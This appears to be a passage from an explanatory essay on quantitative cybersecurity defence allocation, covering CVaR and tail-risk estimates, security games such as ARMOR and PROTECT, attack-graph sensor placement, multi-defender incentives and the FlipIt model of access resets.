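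If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Most published estimates are in that range. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated k at about 0.7 for the number of people whose identities were exposed in a breach. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite two studies of cyber losses that put k between 0.6 and 0.7. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints about cybercrime, most of them about fraud, and its results imply a k of about 1.24, which gives a finite average.

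This difference strongly affects the choice of measure. When k is above 1, the CVaR of a power-law loss is k/(k − 1) times its VaR. That is about five times at k = 1.24 and about seven times at k = 1.17, the value the same study found for one small category of complaint. At k = 1 or below, the expected loss, CVaR and the entropic measure are all infinite, so they can't help compare two defences. VaR stays finite because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

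No firm can lose an infinite amount, so I would cap the loss at whatever would put the firm out of business, as would most firms with limited liability. But Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. With k = 0.7, for example, raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 times the smallest loss raises the average from about 11 to 24 times the smallest loss. The written record should include the cap because it can affect the answer as much as α does.

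Another fix is to use a distribution with a lighter tail, usually the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits one to published medians and 95th percentiles, and acknowledges that the fit understates the extreme tail. As a rough check, a log-normal with the Cyentia Institute's median of $603,000 and 95th percentile of $32 million has a mean of about $11 million, compared with the recorded mean of $14 million.

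More data would help, but little is available. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the sizes of hacking breaches equally well. Carrier Management (2025) reports that only eight of 9,171 insurance claims in one dataset exceeded $100 million. At α = 0.05, a firm with 40 incidents of its own would be averaging only the worst two. CVaR calculated from a small sample also tends to be too low, because minimizing over ν in the formula above fits ν to that particular sample.

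Industry figures can fill part of the gap if they come from firms of similar size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. Even then, one event can account for a large share of the losses. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, caused nearly 20% of the losses in the 103 extreme events covered by Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*.

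### CVaR as an imagined opponent

CVaR averages bad outcomes, but it can also be read as a prediction about an attacker, which makes it much more interesting for security.

A hypothetical opponent sees the finished defence and can change each route's probability from p_i to q_i. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and each q_i can be at most p_i/α. To do the most damage, the opponent gives the route with the largest loss its maximum probability, then does the same for the route with the next largest loss, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The last route to receive any probability may get less than its maximum.

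The routes that the opponent has filled had a total probability of α under the old figures, counting only the part used of the last one. They are therefore exactly the worst fraction α of cases. Each now has its old probability divided by α, so the opponent's expected loss is the average over those cases, which is the CVaR:

CVaR_α(L) = the largest possible sum of q_i × L_i, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and the q_i add up to 1.

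For the unprotected firm with α = 0.5, the opponent can double any probability, so database attacks go from 10% to 20%. The remaining 80% go to the support agent, where attacks cause the next-largest loss. The limit there is above 100%, so it can take all of them. The expected loss is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Averaging the worst half of the original cases also gives (0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 3) / 0.5 = 3.6.

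The opponent chooses probabilities from an uncertainty set, and α fixes the size of that set. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget". When α = 1, the opponent cannot change any of the probabilities. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), α is 0.1 and the opponent raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 100%.

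A firm that minimises CVaR is thus preparing for an attacker who can make any route up to 1/α times as popular as it used to be. This attacker responds to the firm's defences, as real ones do. But the limit is strange because it depends on each route's past popularity. Real attackers are limited by how hard it is to find and learn a new route, which may have little to do with how many people used it last year. With α = 0.1, the imagined attacker can send every attack down a route that used to get 10% of them, but at most 10% of attacks down a route that used to get 1%, even if both are equally easy to learn.

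### The three routes

For every α below 0.6, putting two-thirds of a unit on A and one-third on B gives the lowest CVaR. The loss is then 2 units on every route, so the CVaR is also 2.

To see why nothing does better, suppose the opponent sends one-sixth of attacks to A, one-third to B and half to C. Without reinforcement, each route contributes 1 to the expected loss (6/6, 3/3 and 2/2). The firm's single unit of reinforcement reduces the total from 3 to 2 wherever the firm puts it. The opponent may choose this mix if 1/6 ≤ 0.1/α and 1/2 ≤ 0.3/α, which both hold when α is at most 0.6.

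Above 0.6, the opponent can no longer move enough attacks to A and C. The best placement then puts everything on B, with a CVaR of 1.2/α.

There is no intermediate allocation, so a firm that changes α from 0.59 to 0.61 moves two-thirds of its budget from the database to the support agent. Critics of risk measures worry that managers will choose α to suit a budget, and this example shows how easily they could. A manager who had already bought a filter for the support agent could justify the purchase by choosing α = 0.65. The entropic measure changes the allocation more gradually, and at θ = 1 would put about 54% on A and 46% on B, but a manager could adjust θ in the same way.

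Insurance regulation deals with this by having outsiders set the level. The European Union's Solvency II rules use a value-at-risk level of 0.995, which is α = 0.005 in the notation used here. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) argues that stress tests needn't use a level that extreme, because nobody knows the scenarios' probabilities in advance and the level essentially sets how cautious to be. That seems right for security too, but it makes α a policy decision, which the firm should make before anyone knows which placement it would lead to.

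Caution also has a price. If attackers stay put, the firm loses 2 units per attack instead of 1.2. If they all move to the database, it loses 2 instead of 6. The cautious placement is better on average if the chance of such a move is more than one in six:

1.2 × (1 − s) + 6 × s > 2 when s > 1/6.

I think the tradeoff is worthwhile in this example, because a firm that puts everything on B loses at least 2.5 units in every model from the previous section in which attackers respond.

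Caution can be much more expensive when one route is both remote and ruinous. Suppose a fourth route, D, had a 0.1% share of attacks and would cost 60 units, or $6 million. A designer who looked only at the worst case would put 91% of the reinforcement on D and the rest on A. The support agent, which draws most of the attacks, would get nothing. With CVaR the answer depends on α:

| α | Share on A | Share on B | Share on D |
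|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0% | 91% |

At α = 0.1 the opponent can raise D's share only to 1%, too little to justify protecting D. This limit is the best argument for CVaR over the worst case, because it stops one remote possibility from consuming the budget. But D's 0.1% share is a guess, and if the true share were 1%, the plan for α = 0.1 would be the one in the bottom row.

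### Routes with no record of attacks

The limit that prevents overspending on remote routes can also leave a dangerous one with no protection. Suppose the firm's records contain no attacks on the database, and the other two routes keep their old ratio, with two-thirds of attacks on B and one-third on C. An attack on the database now has probability zero, and it remains zero whether the opponent multiplies it by 10 or by 1,000. Godbout and Durand point out that CVaR affects only events with a nonzero probability.

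For any α below about 0.56, the firm minimises CVaR by putting 0.6 on B and 0.4 on C. An attack on either route then causes a loss of 1.2 units, and CVaR gives 1.2 as the upper limit on the average loss. An attack on the database causes a loss of 6. Choosing a stricter α doesn't help, since even α = 0.001 gives the same placement and the same limit. The entropic measure fails in the same way, because it also gives extra weight to the old probabilities.

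A firm could easily make this mistake. A route may have no recorded attacks because it was difficult to use, because attackers hadn't found it, or because the firm failed to notice the attacks. Even a long record with no attacks on a route doesn't rule out a small chance of one. If 3% of attacks went to the database, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none there in 100 independent attacks.

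One remedy is to estimate the unseen route's probability from the results of a *red team*, people or programs used to attack a system to test it. If one in 20 of the red team's successful intrusions reached the database, the firm could start with 5%. At α = 0.2 the opponent can raise that to 25%, and the best placement is again two-thirds on A and one-third on B.

However, if the firm assigns only a 1% probability to an attack on the database, the opponent can raise it only to 5% at the same α, and the firm still leaves the database unprotected. Protecting it is worthwhile only if the opponent can raise the probability above one-sixth, so α must be less than six times the probability the firm assigns, or below 0.06 in this case. The red team's own habits also affect the firm's probability estimate, so the firm should probably round it up.

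The other remedy is to set the uncertainty set directly. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) includes a mixture of expected loss and CVaR, which amounts to holding part of the old distribution fixed and letting the opponent change the rest. This fits the earlier sorting of attackers quite well. Let s be the share who can switch to any route, while the others go on as before. The firm then minimises

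(1 − s) × (expected loss at past frequencies) + s × (largest loss on any listed route).

The second term includes the database whether or not anyone has attacked it. If there are no recorded attacks on the database, the firm should put everything on B when s is below one-quarter, and two-thirds on A and one-third on B when s is above one-quarter. I prefer this method to CVaR for choosing among routes because a security team can argue sensibly about what share of its attackers could switch, while few people have any intuition for what α should be.

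Both remedies need a complete list of routes. If nobody has thought of a route, it isn't in the formula.

### Choosing which actuators to protect

Some researchers have avoided the problem by applying CVaR only to things the attacker doesn't choose. In *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Actuator attacks*, Anand and Teixeira (2023) consider an industrial process controlled over a wireless network. Its actuators, such as valves and motors, carry out the controller's commands. The defender can protect only a few of them, for instance with encryption, and the attacker can send false commands to the rest.

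The defender doesn't know exactly how the process behaves, but can draw samples of how it might. The attacker knows everything. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose a set of actuators to protect.
2. For each sampled version of the process, calculate the most damage the attacker could do through the unprotected actuators without setting off the alarm.
3. Average the worst fraction of these results to get the CVaR.
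4. Find the set of actuators that makes the CVaR smallest.

The exact calculation is hard, so Anand and Teixeira replace the damage with an upper bound that a computer can minimise quickly.

The first example has four actuators and 100 samples. Minimising the CVaR, here the average loss over the worst 20% of samples, led to protecting actuators 2 and 4, whereas a designer who ignored the uncertainty would have protected 1 and 4. Protecting 2 and 4 gave a lower CVaR and a lower maximum loss, on both the original samples and new ones. It also made one simple attack detectable at the normal alarm threshold, while the alarm never sounded with 1 and 4 protected. The worst damage from that attack was about the same under both choices.

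In a second example with six actuators, minimising CVaR selected 1, 2 and 3, while minimising the worst case selected 1, 2 and 6. The CVaR selection also did well on the worst actual damage, even though minimising the worst case should do best on that measure. This was possible because both methods minimised the upper bound, which can rank the options differently from the damage itself. An exhaustive search using the actual damage selected 2, 3 and 6, though its CVaR differed by only 0.02. With 100 samples, the approximate method took under 4 seconds, compared with more than 4 minutes for an exhaustive search using the same upper bound.

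These are small simulated systems, and Anand and Teixeira accept that an all-knowing attacker may be unrealistic. It still makes sense to treat chance and the attacker's choices differently, as they do. They use CVaR for how the process behaves, because that depends on chance. For the attacker's choices they assume a best response, so a lack of past attacks on an actuator doesn't lower its assessed risk. The firm in the example could likewise use CVaR for how much a stolen database might cost, and the worst case or the mixture above for which route the thief takes.

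Anand and Teixeira's earlier study, *Risk-averse controller design against data injection attacks on actuators* (2022), is a useful warning about small samples. They used CVaR to design the controller itself and compared it with a controller designed without regard to uncertainty. Over 100 versions of the process, the CVaR controller lowered the median damage. They also gave a certificate that limits how often the upper-bound measure for a new version of the process will exceed a stated threshold.

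The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees almost nothing in their example. Their formula gives the average chance of exceeding the threshold as (m + d)/(N + 1), where N is the number of samples, m is the number in the tail and d is the number of adjustable settings in the controller. With N = 11, m = 1 and d = 9, that is 10/12, or 83%. Reducing it to 5% would have required 199 samples.

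### Setting and recording α

A firm that decides to use CVaR can set α in an afternoon if it already has a list of routes and losses. The people who would be held responsible for a disaster should take part, and the team that will spend the money shouldn't decide alone.

1. List every route, including those with no recorded attacks. For each, write down its past share of attacks, the loss and any cap on the loss. Give unseen routes a probability and note where it came from.
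2. Before calculating any placement, ask how popular each valuable route could become. If the database had 10% of attacks and could plausibly draw half, then α = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Do this for each route that could cause serious harm and use the smallest answer.
3. If CVaR is also going to cover the size of losses, count the cases in the tail. With fewer than about ten, use industry data for firms of similar size, and treat the result as a rough guide even then.
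4. Calculate the placement at the chosen α, at half of it and at double. If the answer changes, show the decision-makers all three. Godbout and Durand found that, for decisions made in several steps, a popular method can't always produce a single plan that is best at every level, and they recommend a separate plan for each level of interest.
5. If two placements have the same CVaR, take the one with the lower expected loss.
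6. Write down the loss on each route if every attack went there. This takes a minute and would have exposed the unprotected database at once.
7. Record α, the reason for it, the date and who approved it. Anyone who changes α after seeing the costs should have to explain why in writing.

For the three-route firm, the record could be short: "We set α = 0.2 because database attacks could rise from 10% to 50%. We put two-thirds of the reinforcement on A and one-third on B. The loss is 2 units per attack on any route. This placement adds 0.8 units of loss per attack if attackers don't move. The placement is the same at α = 0.1 and α = 0.4. We will review it in three months, or sooner if switching gets easier."

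## Place the reinforcements

Setting α at 0.2 led the firm to place two-thirds of its reinforcement on Route A (the customer database), one-third on Route B (the AI support agent) and none on Route C (the build server). It could have found the same placement without α or any record of past attacks by assuming that attackers will see the defence and take the route that gains them the most. The same assumption leads to methods for real networks, where one control may block several routes and calculating by hand is not enough.

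### Equalising the losses

A defender who commits first has to solve the attacker's problem as part of its own. Write x for the placement, U_i(x) for what the attacker gains on route i, and L_i(x) for what the defender loses there. The defender chooses x, within the budget, to

minimise L_k(x), where k is the route with the largest U_k(x).

In the three-route example, the attacker gains whatever the firm loses, so the attacker always takes the route with the largest remaining loss. The problem becomes

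minimise the largest of 6(1 − a), 3(1 − b) and 2(1 − c), where a + b + c = 1.

The firm can solve it by repeatedly bringing down the largest loss:

1. Route A has the largest loss, so reinforce it alone until its loss falls from 6 to 3, the same as on B. This takes half a unit.
2. A and B now tie. Reinforcing only one of them would send attackers to the other, so bring both down together. Going from 3 to 2 takes one-sixth of a unit on A and one-third on B. B needs twice as much because each unit there prevents half as much loss.
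3. Stop, because the budget has run out (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1). The firm now loses 2 units wherever the attacker goes.

For any number of separate routes, keeping the largest loss at or below t requires a budget equal to the sum of max(0, 1 − t/v_i) over all routes, where v_i is the unprotected loss on route i.

| Largest loss | On A | On B | On C | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
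| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 |

The first half-unit of reinforcement cuts the largest loss by 3, the second cuts it by 1, and a third would cut it by only 0.5. The gains shrink because more routes tie for the largest loss, and the firm has to reinforce all the tied routes at once to reduce it. Reinforcement on any one route remains equally effective throughout.

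Game theorists call problems like this security games. Many of them involve guards rather than filters, and x_i is then the probability that a guard is at target i. One guard who spends two-thirds of shifts at A and one-third at B, in an unpredictable order, gives the firm the same average losses as the placement above.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether this kind of model always fits. Those doubts don't matter much in the three-route example, because the firm loses 2 units whether or not attackers have studied the defence.

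### When spreading is worth the cost

As the earlier comparison showed, this placement beats putting everything on B if the chance that attackers move to the database is above one in six. The same threshold applies to each part of the transfer, because every tenth of a unit shifted from B to A adds 0.12 to the loss if attackers keep their old habits and subtracts 0.6 if they move, until the loss on A reaches 2. A firm that puts the chance above one in six should therefore make the whole transfer, and a firm that puts it lower should make none of it.

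The threshold applies only to attackers who would move to the database. If the database were too hard to reach and they went to the build server instead, the firm would lose 2 units under either placement.

Attackers may also use several routes at once. The table shows the most the firm could lose.

| Routes attacked at once | Everything on B | 2/3 on A, 1/3 on B | Everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|
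| One | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Three | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Against one or two attacks, no placement does better than the spread placement. Against three, the firm should put all its reinforcements on A. Attackers who are already using every route can't move to another, so the firm only needs to put reinforcements where they prevent the most loss.

### One control on several routes

A single control in an attack graph can protect more than one route. In Singhal and Ou's small network, for example, repairing the shared database flaw cut off all three paths. Suppose Routes A and B both pass through the same log-in service, and reinforcing it protects both equally. The firm can then put three-quarters of a unit there and one-quarter on Route C, and the largest loss falls from 2 to 1.5.

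If A and C shared the service instead, the largest loss would stay at 2. The firm had placed no reinforcement on C, so it would still need its whole budget to bring A and B down to 2. The value of a control therefore depends on how many of the routes it covers are ones attackers would otherwise choose, not on how many it covers in total.

The opposite problem is that a control may achieve nothing by itself. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker has an 80% chance of reaching a target by either of two short paths and a 35% chance by a long one. If the defender completely blocks one short path and the attacker finds out, the attacker takes the other and still succeeds 80% of the time. Blocking both short paths would cut the chance of success to 35%. A manager who tested each control separately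 would conclude that neither was worth buying.

Kouam and Rass also study larger graphs. Their attacker is already inside the network, at a point the defender doesn't know, and scouts the defences before moving on. The defender inspects at random times. If the attacker takes steps at an average rate λ and the defender inspects at an average rate μ, the attacker completes at least n steps before the next inspection with probability

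(λ / (λ + μ))^n.

In the tests, the attacker averages two steps per inspection, which gives a 44% chance of completing two steps and a 13% chance of completing five.

One test used the attack graph of a mobile warehouse robot. The graph has 16 points, one of which lies on many of the routes. With a single sensor, the simple rule of guarding the shortest path picked the same point as the full calculation. With five sensors, the attacker succeeded 16.7% of the time against the simple rule and 2.5% against the calculated placement. The calculated placement was also the same however much the attacker knew, so a defender with a clear bottleneck may not need to find out how much attackers know.

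Another test used a deliberately vulnerable web application with 33 points and four largely separate ways in. Guarding the shortest path hardly helped, because the attacker switched to a parallel one. With five sensors placed by that rule, attackers succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 9% under the calculated placement, which gave priority to a database on two of the four ways in.

The simple rule is a weak baseline, since a competent engineer would also look for shared points. The model assumes that sensors never miss an intruder and that the defender learns nothing from one inspection to the next. So the 9% is not a forecast for any real system, but attackers would still switch to parallel paths if the sensors were imperfect.

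Layers of defence need a slightly different calculation. If an outer checkpoint detects a share D₁ of intruders and an inner one detects a share D₂ of those who remain, together they detect

D₁ + D₂(1 − D₁).

If the outer checkpoint has a 50% chance of detecting an attacker and the inner one has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one does is 70%. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* maximizes this combined chance on the path where it is lowest. In the paper's example, the solution stayed the same when traffic on two of the nine outer paths rose tenfold, because it doesn't depend on where past traffic went.

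### Solving larger networks

A defender with five sensors and 500 machines has about 255 billion ways to place them. Trying each one and working out the attacker's response would take far too long, so researchers usually write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some quantities can take any value and others only 0 or 1. For a security game it contains:

- a probability for each placement the defender might use;
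- a 0-or-1 switch for each possible attack, with exactly one switch on;
- a rule that the attack with its switch on must pay the attacker at least as much as any other;
- the defender's loss from that attack, which the program makes as small as possible.

The software saves time by discarding whole groups of settings once it can show that none of them would beat the best solution found so far.

*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) uses this approach to place honeypots, which are decoy machines that expose any intruder who enters them. Several attackers move through the network at the same time, with different targets and exploits. Each takes the easiest path its exploits allow. After each round, the defender updates the probabilities of the attackers' types and places the honeypots again. The method ran in about a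 second in total on networks of 500 machines and more than 1,500 links.

It did less well at the start. With only one honeypot, it sometimes gave worse results than placing the honeypot at random or on the most valuable machine, because the defender began by treating all attacker types as equally likely. In a smaller case study with 15 machines, honeypots stopped every attacker within a few rounds, but in at least five of the seven scenarios an attacker got through in the first round. Catching an attacker later does little for a firm whose customer database has already been stolen.

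The program may not stay fast as the number of attackers grows, because it considers every combination of their paths. Park and Dagher tested it with two attackers. If each attacker has 100 possible paths, there are 10,000 combinations for two attackers and 10 billion for five. Park and Dagher also leave to future work attackers who share intelligence, who would learn most quickly where the honeypots are.

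For layered sites, *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* uses another way to avoid searching every combination. Four inner and eight outer sensors, each at one of 100 levels, would have 10²⁴ combinations. The method instead solves the problem for one inner and one outer sensor at every budget, stores the answers in a table, and merges tables until it has covered the whole site. On an old desktop computer, one example took 117 seconds with fixed traffic and 3,102 seconds, still under an hour, with an adaptive adversary. The second table had four times as many entries, so preparing for an adaptive adversary took about seven times as long per entry.

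### Patrols at airports, ports and parks

The best-known security game in practical use is ARMOR, a program that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed sequence, so anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next location (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). From August 2007, ARMOR gave them random schedules weighted towards the more important targets.

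In ARMOR's game model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one. Because this comparison relies on the payoffs and attacker behaviour that ARMOR already assumes, it shows that the program solves its model well, but not that it would halve the number of dogs the airport needs. Taylor and colleagues therefore also cite laboratory games in which people tried to steal pirates' treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition, including those where players could see little or nothing of the defence.

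The record at the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009 alone, seven stops turned up firearms. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years and that firearm and drug seizures increased significantly after its introduction. But a larger security budget also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, which would have produced more seizures under almost any schedule.

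Seizures are also an ambiguous measure of deterrence, because the police should find less if a new schedule frightens smugglers away. A rise could mean better checkpoints or more smuggling, and a fall could mean deterrence or failing checkpoints. To measure deterrence directly, the police would need to count the attacks that nobody attempted. They could have switched ARMOR on and off on alternate days, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

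The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011 and in New York in February 2012, according to *Physical security to cybersecurity* (2015). Boston's patrols had followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another, but this pattern disappeared after PROTECT began. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. With no extra boats, crews also began reporting illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. However, crews had received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the improvements can't be credited entirely to the program.

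Rangers tested a program for anti-poaching patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in April 2014. The later Ugandan trial that Ford described had a more impressive result, a tenfold rise in finds, but it tested predictions of where poachers had been active. Neither result shows how many animals the patrols saved, or where poachers went once they noticed the patrols.

The Los Angeles Metro offered better conditions for an experiment, because fare evasion is common enough to count and nobody dies if a schedule fails. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games, in both duration and number of officers. According to *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), the program's schedules led to better results on fare evasion than static methods. Fare dodgers respond to inspections, so the trial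 is evidence about people who adapt, but they have much less reason than a professional thief to study the defence.

These systems generally gave organisations less predictable schedules that their staff were willing to use. Nobody has shown how many serious attacks the systems prevented, and such attacks are probably too rare for anyone to measure this.

### Defenders who protect only themselves

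So far, the placement problem has had one defender who cares equally about every route. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) study what happens when several defenders each protect their own targets and the attacker chooses the least protected one.

Suppose ten firms would each lose $1 million from a successful attack, full protection costs $300,000 a firm, and there will be one attack. Without any protection, one firm loses $1 million. But each firm can send the attacker elsewhere by protecting itself slightly more than the others, and this race ends only when all ten have full protection. Together they spend $3 million to avoid a loss of $1 million. A firm that dropped out would save $300,000 but attract an attack that costs it $1 million.

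The waste grows in proportion to the number of defenders in this simplest version of Lou and colleagues' model, but it has a limit in a more general version. The waste also depends on the assumption of a single attack. If attackers could rob all ten firms in the same period, the $3 million would be well worth spending.

Connections between defenders have the opposite effect: if an intruder in one firm can move to its suppliers and customers, each firm's protection also helps the others, and some will leave the spending to their neighbours. Lou and colleagues tested both effects on models of networks, including real power grids. Splitting the system among more defenders increased over-spending when connections were weak. With strong connections, a moderate number of defenders spent too little, but a very large number sometimes came close to the best result for everyone.

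More spending may not mean fewer attacks. *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* (Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2023) compares connected defenders who commit before the attacker with those who choose at the same time. Moving first often leads defenders to invest less. Some firms that had relied on their neighbours then have to spend more on their own security, and in some cases the attacker responds with more effort.

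The same thing can happen inside a single firm. If the teams responsible for the database, the support agent and the build server each receive a third of the budget, the remaining losses are 4, 2 and about 1.3. The attacker then attacks the database, and the firm loses 4 units, twice as much as necessary, even though each team spent its share well. Giving one person the authority to move money between teams would fix this more cheaply than new software.

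### Misjudged probabilities and wrong losses

People who make these decisions often give small probabilities too much weight, a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built into their prospect theory. One formula for it, from the economist Drazen Prelec, converts a true probability p into the weight

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ is between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.65, a 10% chance of a break-in feels like 18%, and a 1% chance feels like 7%. Suppose a manager can either cut one route's risk from 10% to 1%, or cut another's from 1% to zero, with the same potential loss on both routes. The first option prevents nine times as much expected loss but feels less than twice as valuable to the manager. If the second option costs less, the manager may choose it and leave the first route's risk at 10%.

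It's not clear how well a formula for people's choices between gambles describes security professionals who use spreadsheets. Still, an easy precaution is to state both options as break-ins prevented per 1,000 attempts, so that the choice is between 90 and 10.

This bias wouldn't correct the firm's reliance on past attacks, either. The firm would perceive the database's 10% share of attacks as 18%, but it would still see the support agent as the better place to spend the whole budget.

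Errors in the loss estimates can do more damage. If the firm puts two-thirds on A and one-third on B, but an attack on the build server causes a loss of 4 units instead of 2, attackers target the build server and the firm loses 4. With the right estimate, it could have limited the loss to about 2.7. If instead an attack on the database causes twice the expected loss, the firm also loses 4, compared with 2.4 under the best placement.

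An extra unit of loss on a route adds 1 − x_i to the damage, where x_i is the reinforcement already there, so it adds a third of a unit on A and a full unit on C. The firm should therefore check its loss estimates most carefully on the routes it has decided not to protect, though most firms probably do the reverse. The estimate for the build server needs particular scrutiny because the worst claims for faulty software have been so large.

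Multiplying every loss by the same number does not change where the reinforcement should go. Taylor and colleagues found something similar when they quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack. ARMOR's strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule.

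Park and Dagher's method is sensitive to a less obvious setting, which controls how quickly an ordinary machine's value falls with each step away from the targets. If each step leaves 30% or less of the value, the program places no honeypots because they aren't worth their cost. At 40% it places several, and an engineer could choose either figure without much thought.

### Plans that are too cautious

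A placement that limits the worst loss can lose more than necessary to an attacker who doesn't want to cause that loss. Suppose the firm's thieves want only quick refunds and would never attack a database. The firm would lose 2 units to each thief with the spread placement, but nothing if it put all its reinforcements on B. It accepts the extra loss because it doesn't know what the thieves want, or doesn't trust its estimate.

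*Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) identifies when this kind of caution has a large downside. In its model, a planner decides which members of a network to connect. Members prefer to use the same standard as their neighbours, and one of the two standards is better for everyone. An adversary adds fake neighbours who always use the worse one. A malicious adversary wants to do as much harm as possible, while an "advertiser" only wants as many members as possible to adopt the worse standard.

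The cost of preparing for the malicious adversary and meeting the advertiser depends on the adversary's strength. In one of Collins and Brown's examples:

- With fewer than 117 fake neighbours, connecting the members in a single chain works well against both adversaries.
- Between 117 and 183, a planner who fears malice breaks the network into separate pairs and accepts that some will fall. Against an advertiser, one dense cluster would have kept every connected member on the better standard.
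- Above 183, separate pairs are best against both.

Over-caution therefore does harm mainly against moderately strong adversaries. When the adversary is weak, the cautious plan gives up very little, and an even smaller share in larger networks. When the adversary is very strong, the cautious plan is correct. The model is very different from computer intrusion, so its numbers don't apply there, but over-caution probably still does the most harm against moderately strong attackers. Against them, it is worthwhile for a firm to learn what its attackers want, for example from what they took and what they ignored in earlier incidents.

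### The case against game theory in cybersecurity

Airports and ports have used security games for years, but few organizations use them to protect computer networks. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that successful implementations in cybersecurity are difficult to identify. One reason it gives is that security analysts are in such demand, and so busy watching networks, that they have little time to work with game theorists. Years later, Collins and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, practitioners still hadn't widely adopted the methods.

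Besides the missing information about adversaries, Collins and colleagues object that most models have only two players. A defender under frequent attack may not know whether it faces one attacker with many addresses or many attackers. Both sides also tend to act at the same pace in these models, although an automated attack can move faster than a human defender. Often, everyone in the model can see which computers the attacker controls. Many models give the best settings for one fixed set of figures but no method for recalculating them as the figures change.

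These are serious objections to a program presented as finding the optimal defence. They are weaker against the placement in the three-route example, which uses no information about attackers' preferences, skill or numbers. It needs only a list of routes, the loss on each and an estimate of how much reinforcement helps. Most firms would otherwise use last year's attack percentages, which requires the same information and the assumption that attackers won't change routes. However, a plan that ignores attackers' preferences will sometimes be too cautious.

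The list of routes is probably the bigger problem. An airport has a handful of entry roads and eight terminals, and nobody can add another terminal overnight. But a firm's network may gain a new route whenever an employee connects a new tool to the support agent. The more exact the calculated placement looks, the easier it is to forget the routes it leaves out.

Collins and colleagues recommend models that use data defenders already have, such as alerts from intrusion detectors and standard severity scores for software flaws. They also conclude that every approach they reviewed gives at least partial guidance. For most firms, it will be more useful for rejecting bad placements than for finding a perfect one. In the example, a wrong estimate could easily make 60% on A better than 67%. But putting everything on B would be the best placement against attackers who can switch freely only if the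 database and the build server were both almost worthless to them.

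## Change the defence as attackers learn it

The placement that holds the firm's loss to 2 units per attack is still a static defence, so a mistake in it lasts until someone at the firm notices. The firm could instead keep changing its defence at times attackers can't predict, in response to the attacks it observes, or as directed by a program trained in a simulator. But changing the defence costs money and sometimes gives attackers new information or a new way to mislead the firm.

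### When to reset access

The three-route example has no clock, but time matters a great deal once an intruder has stolen a password or a key. The intruder keeps that access until the firm resets it, and the firm may not know that anything is wrong. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, turn this situation into a game. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and neither finds out who had control until making a move. Each player's score is

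share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per day),

where the cost of a move is measured in days of control.

If the firm resets access to its build server every 10 days on a known schedule, an attacker who breaks back in just after each reset holds the server almost all the time. The firm then pays for resets that give it almost no protection. Keeping the schedule secret helps only briefly, because attackers can work it out from when their stolen passwords stop working.

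Now suppose the resets still come every 10 days on average, but a reset is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. The date of the last reset then gives no clue to the next. van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker can do no better than return at regular intervals or give up. If resets come at an average rate of λ per day and the attacker returns every δ days, the attacker's share of the time is

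(1 − e^(−λδ)) / (λδ).

For λ = 0.1 and δ = 10, this is 63%. The firm has raised its share from almost nothing to 37% without any extra resets.

Attackers return more often when breaking in costs less. Another formula in the same paper gives 10 days as the best interval between break-ins if each one costs the attacker the value of 2.6 days of control. If that cost falls tenfold, the best interval shrinks to 2.5 days and the attacker's share rises to 88%. The firm would have to reset access once a day on average to bring the share back to 63%.

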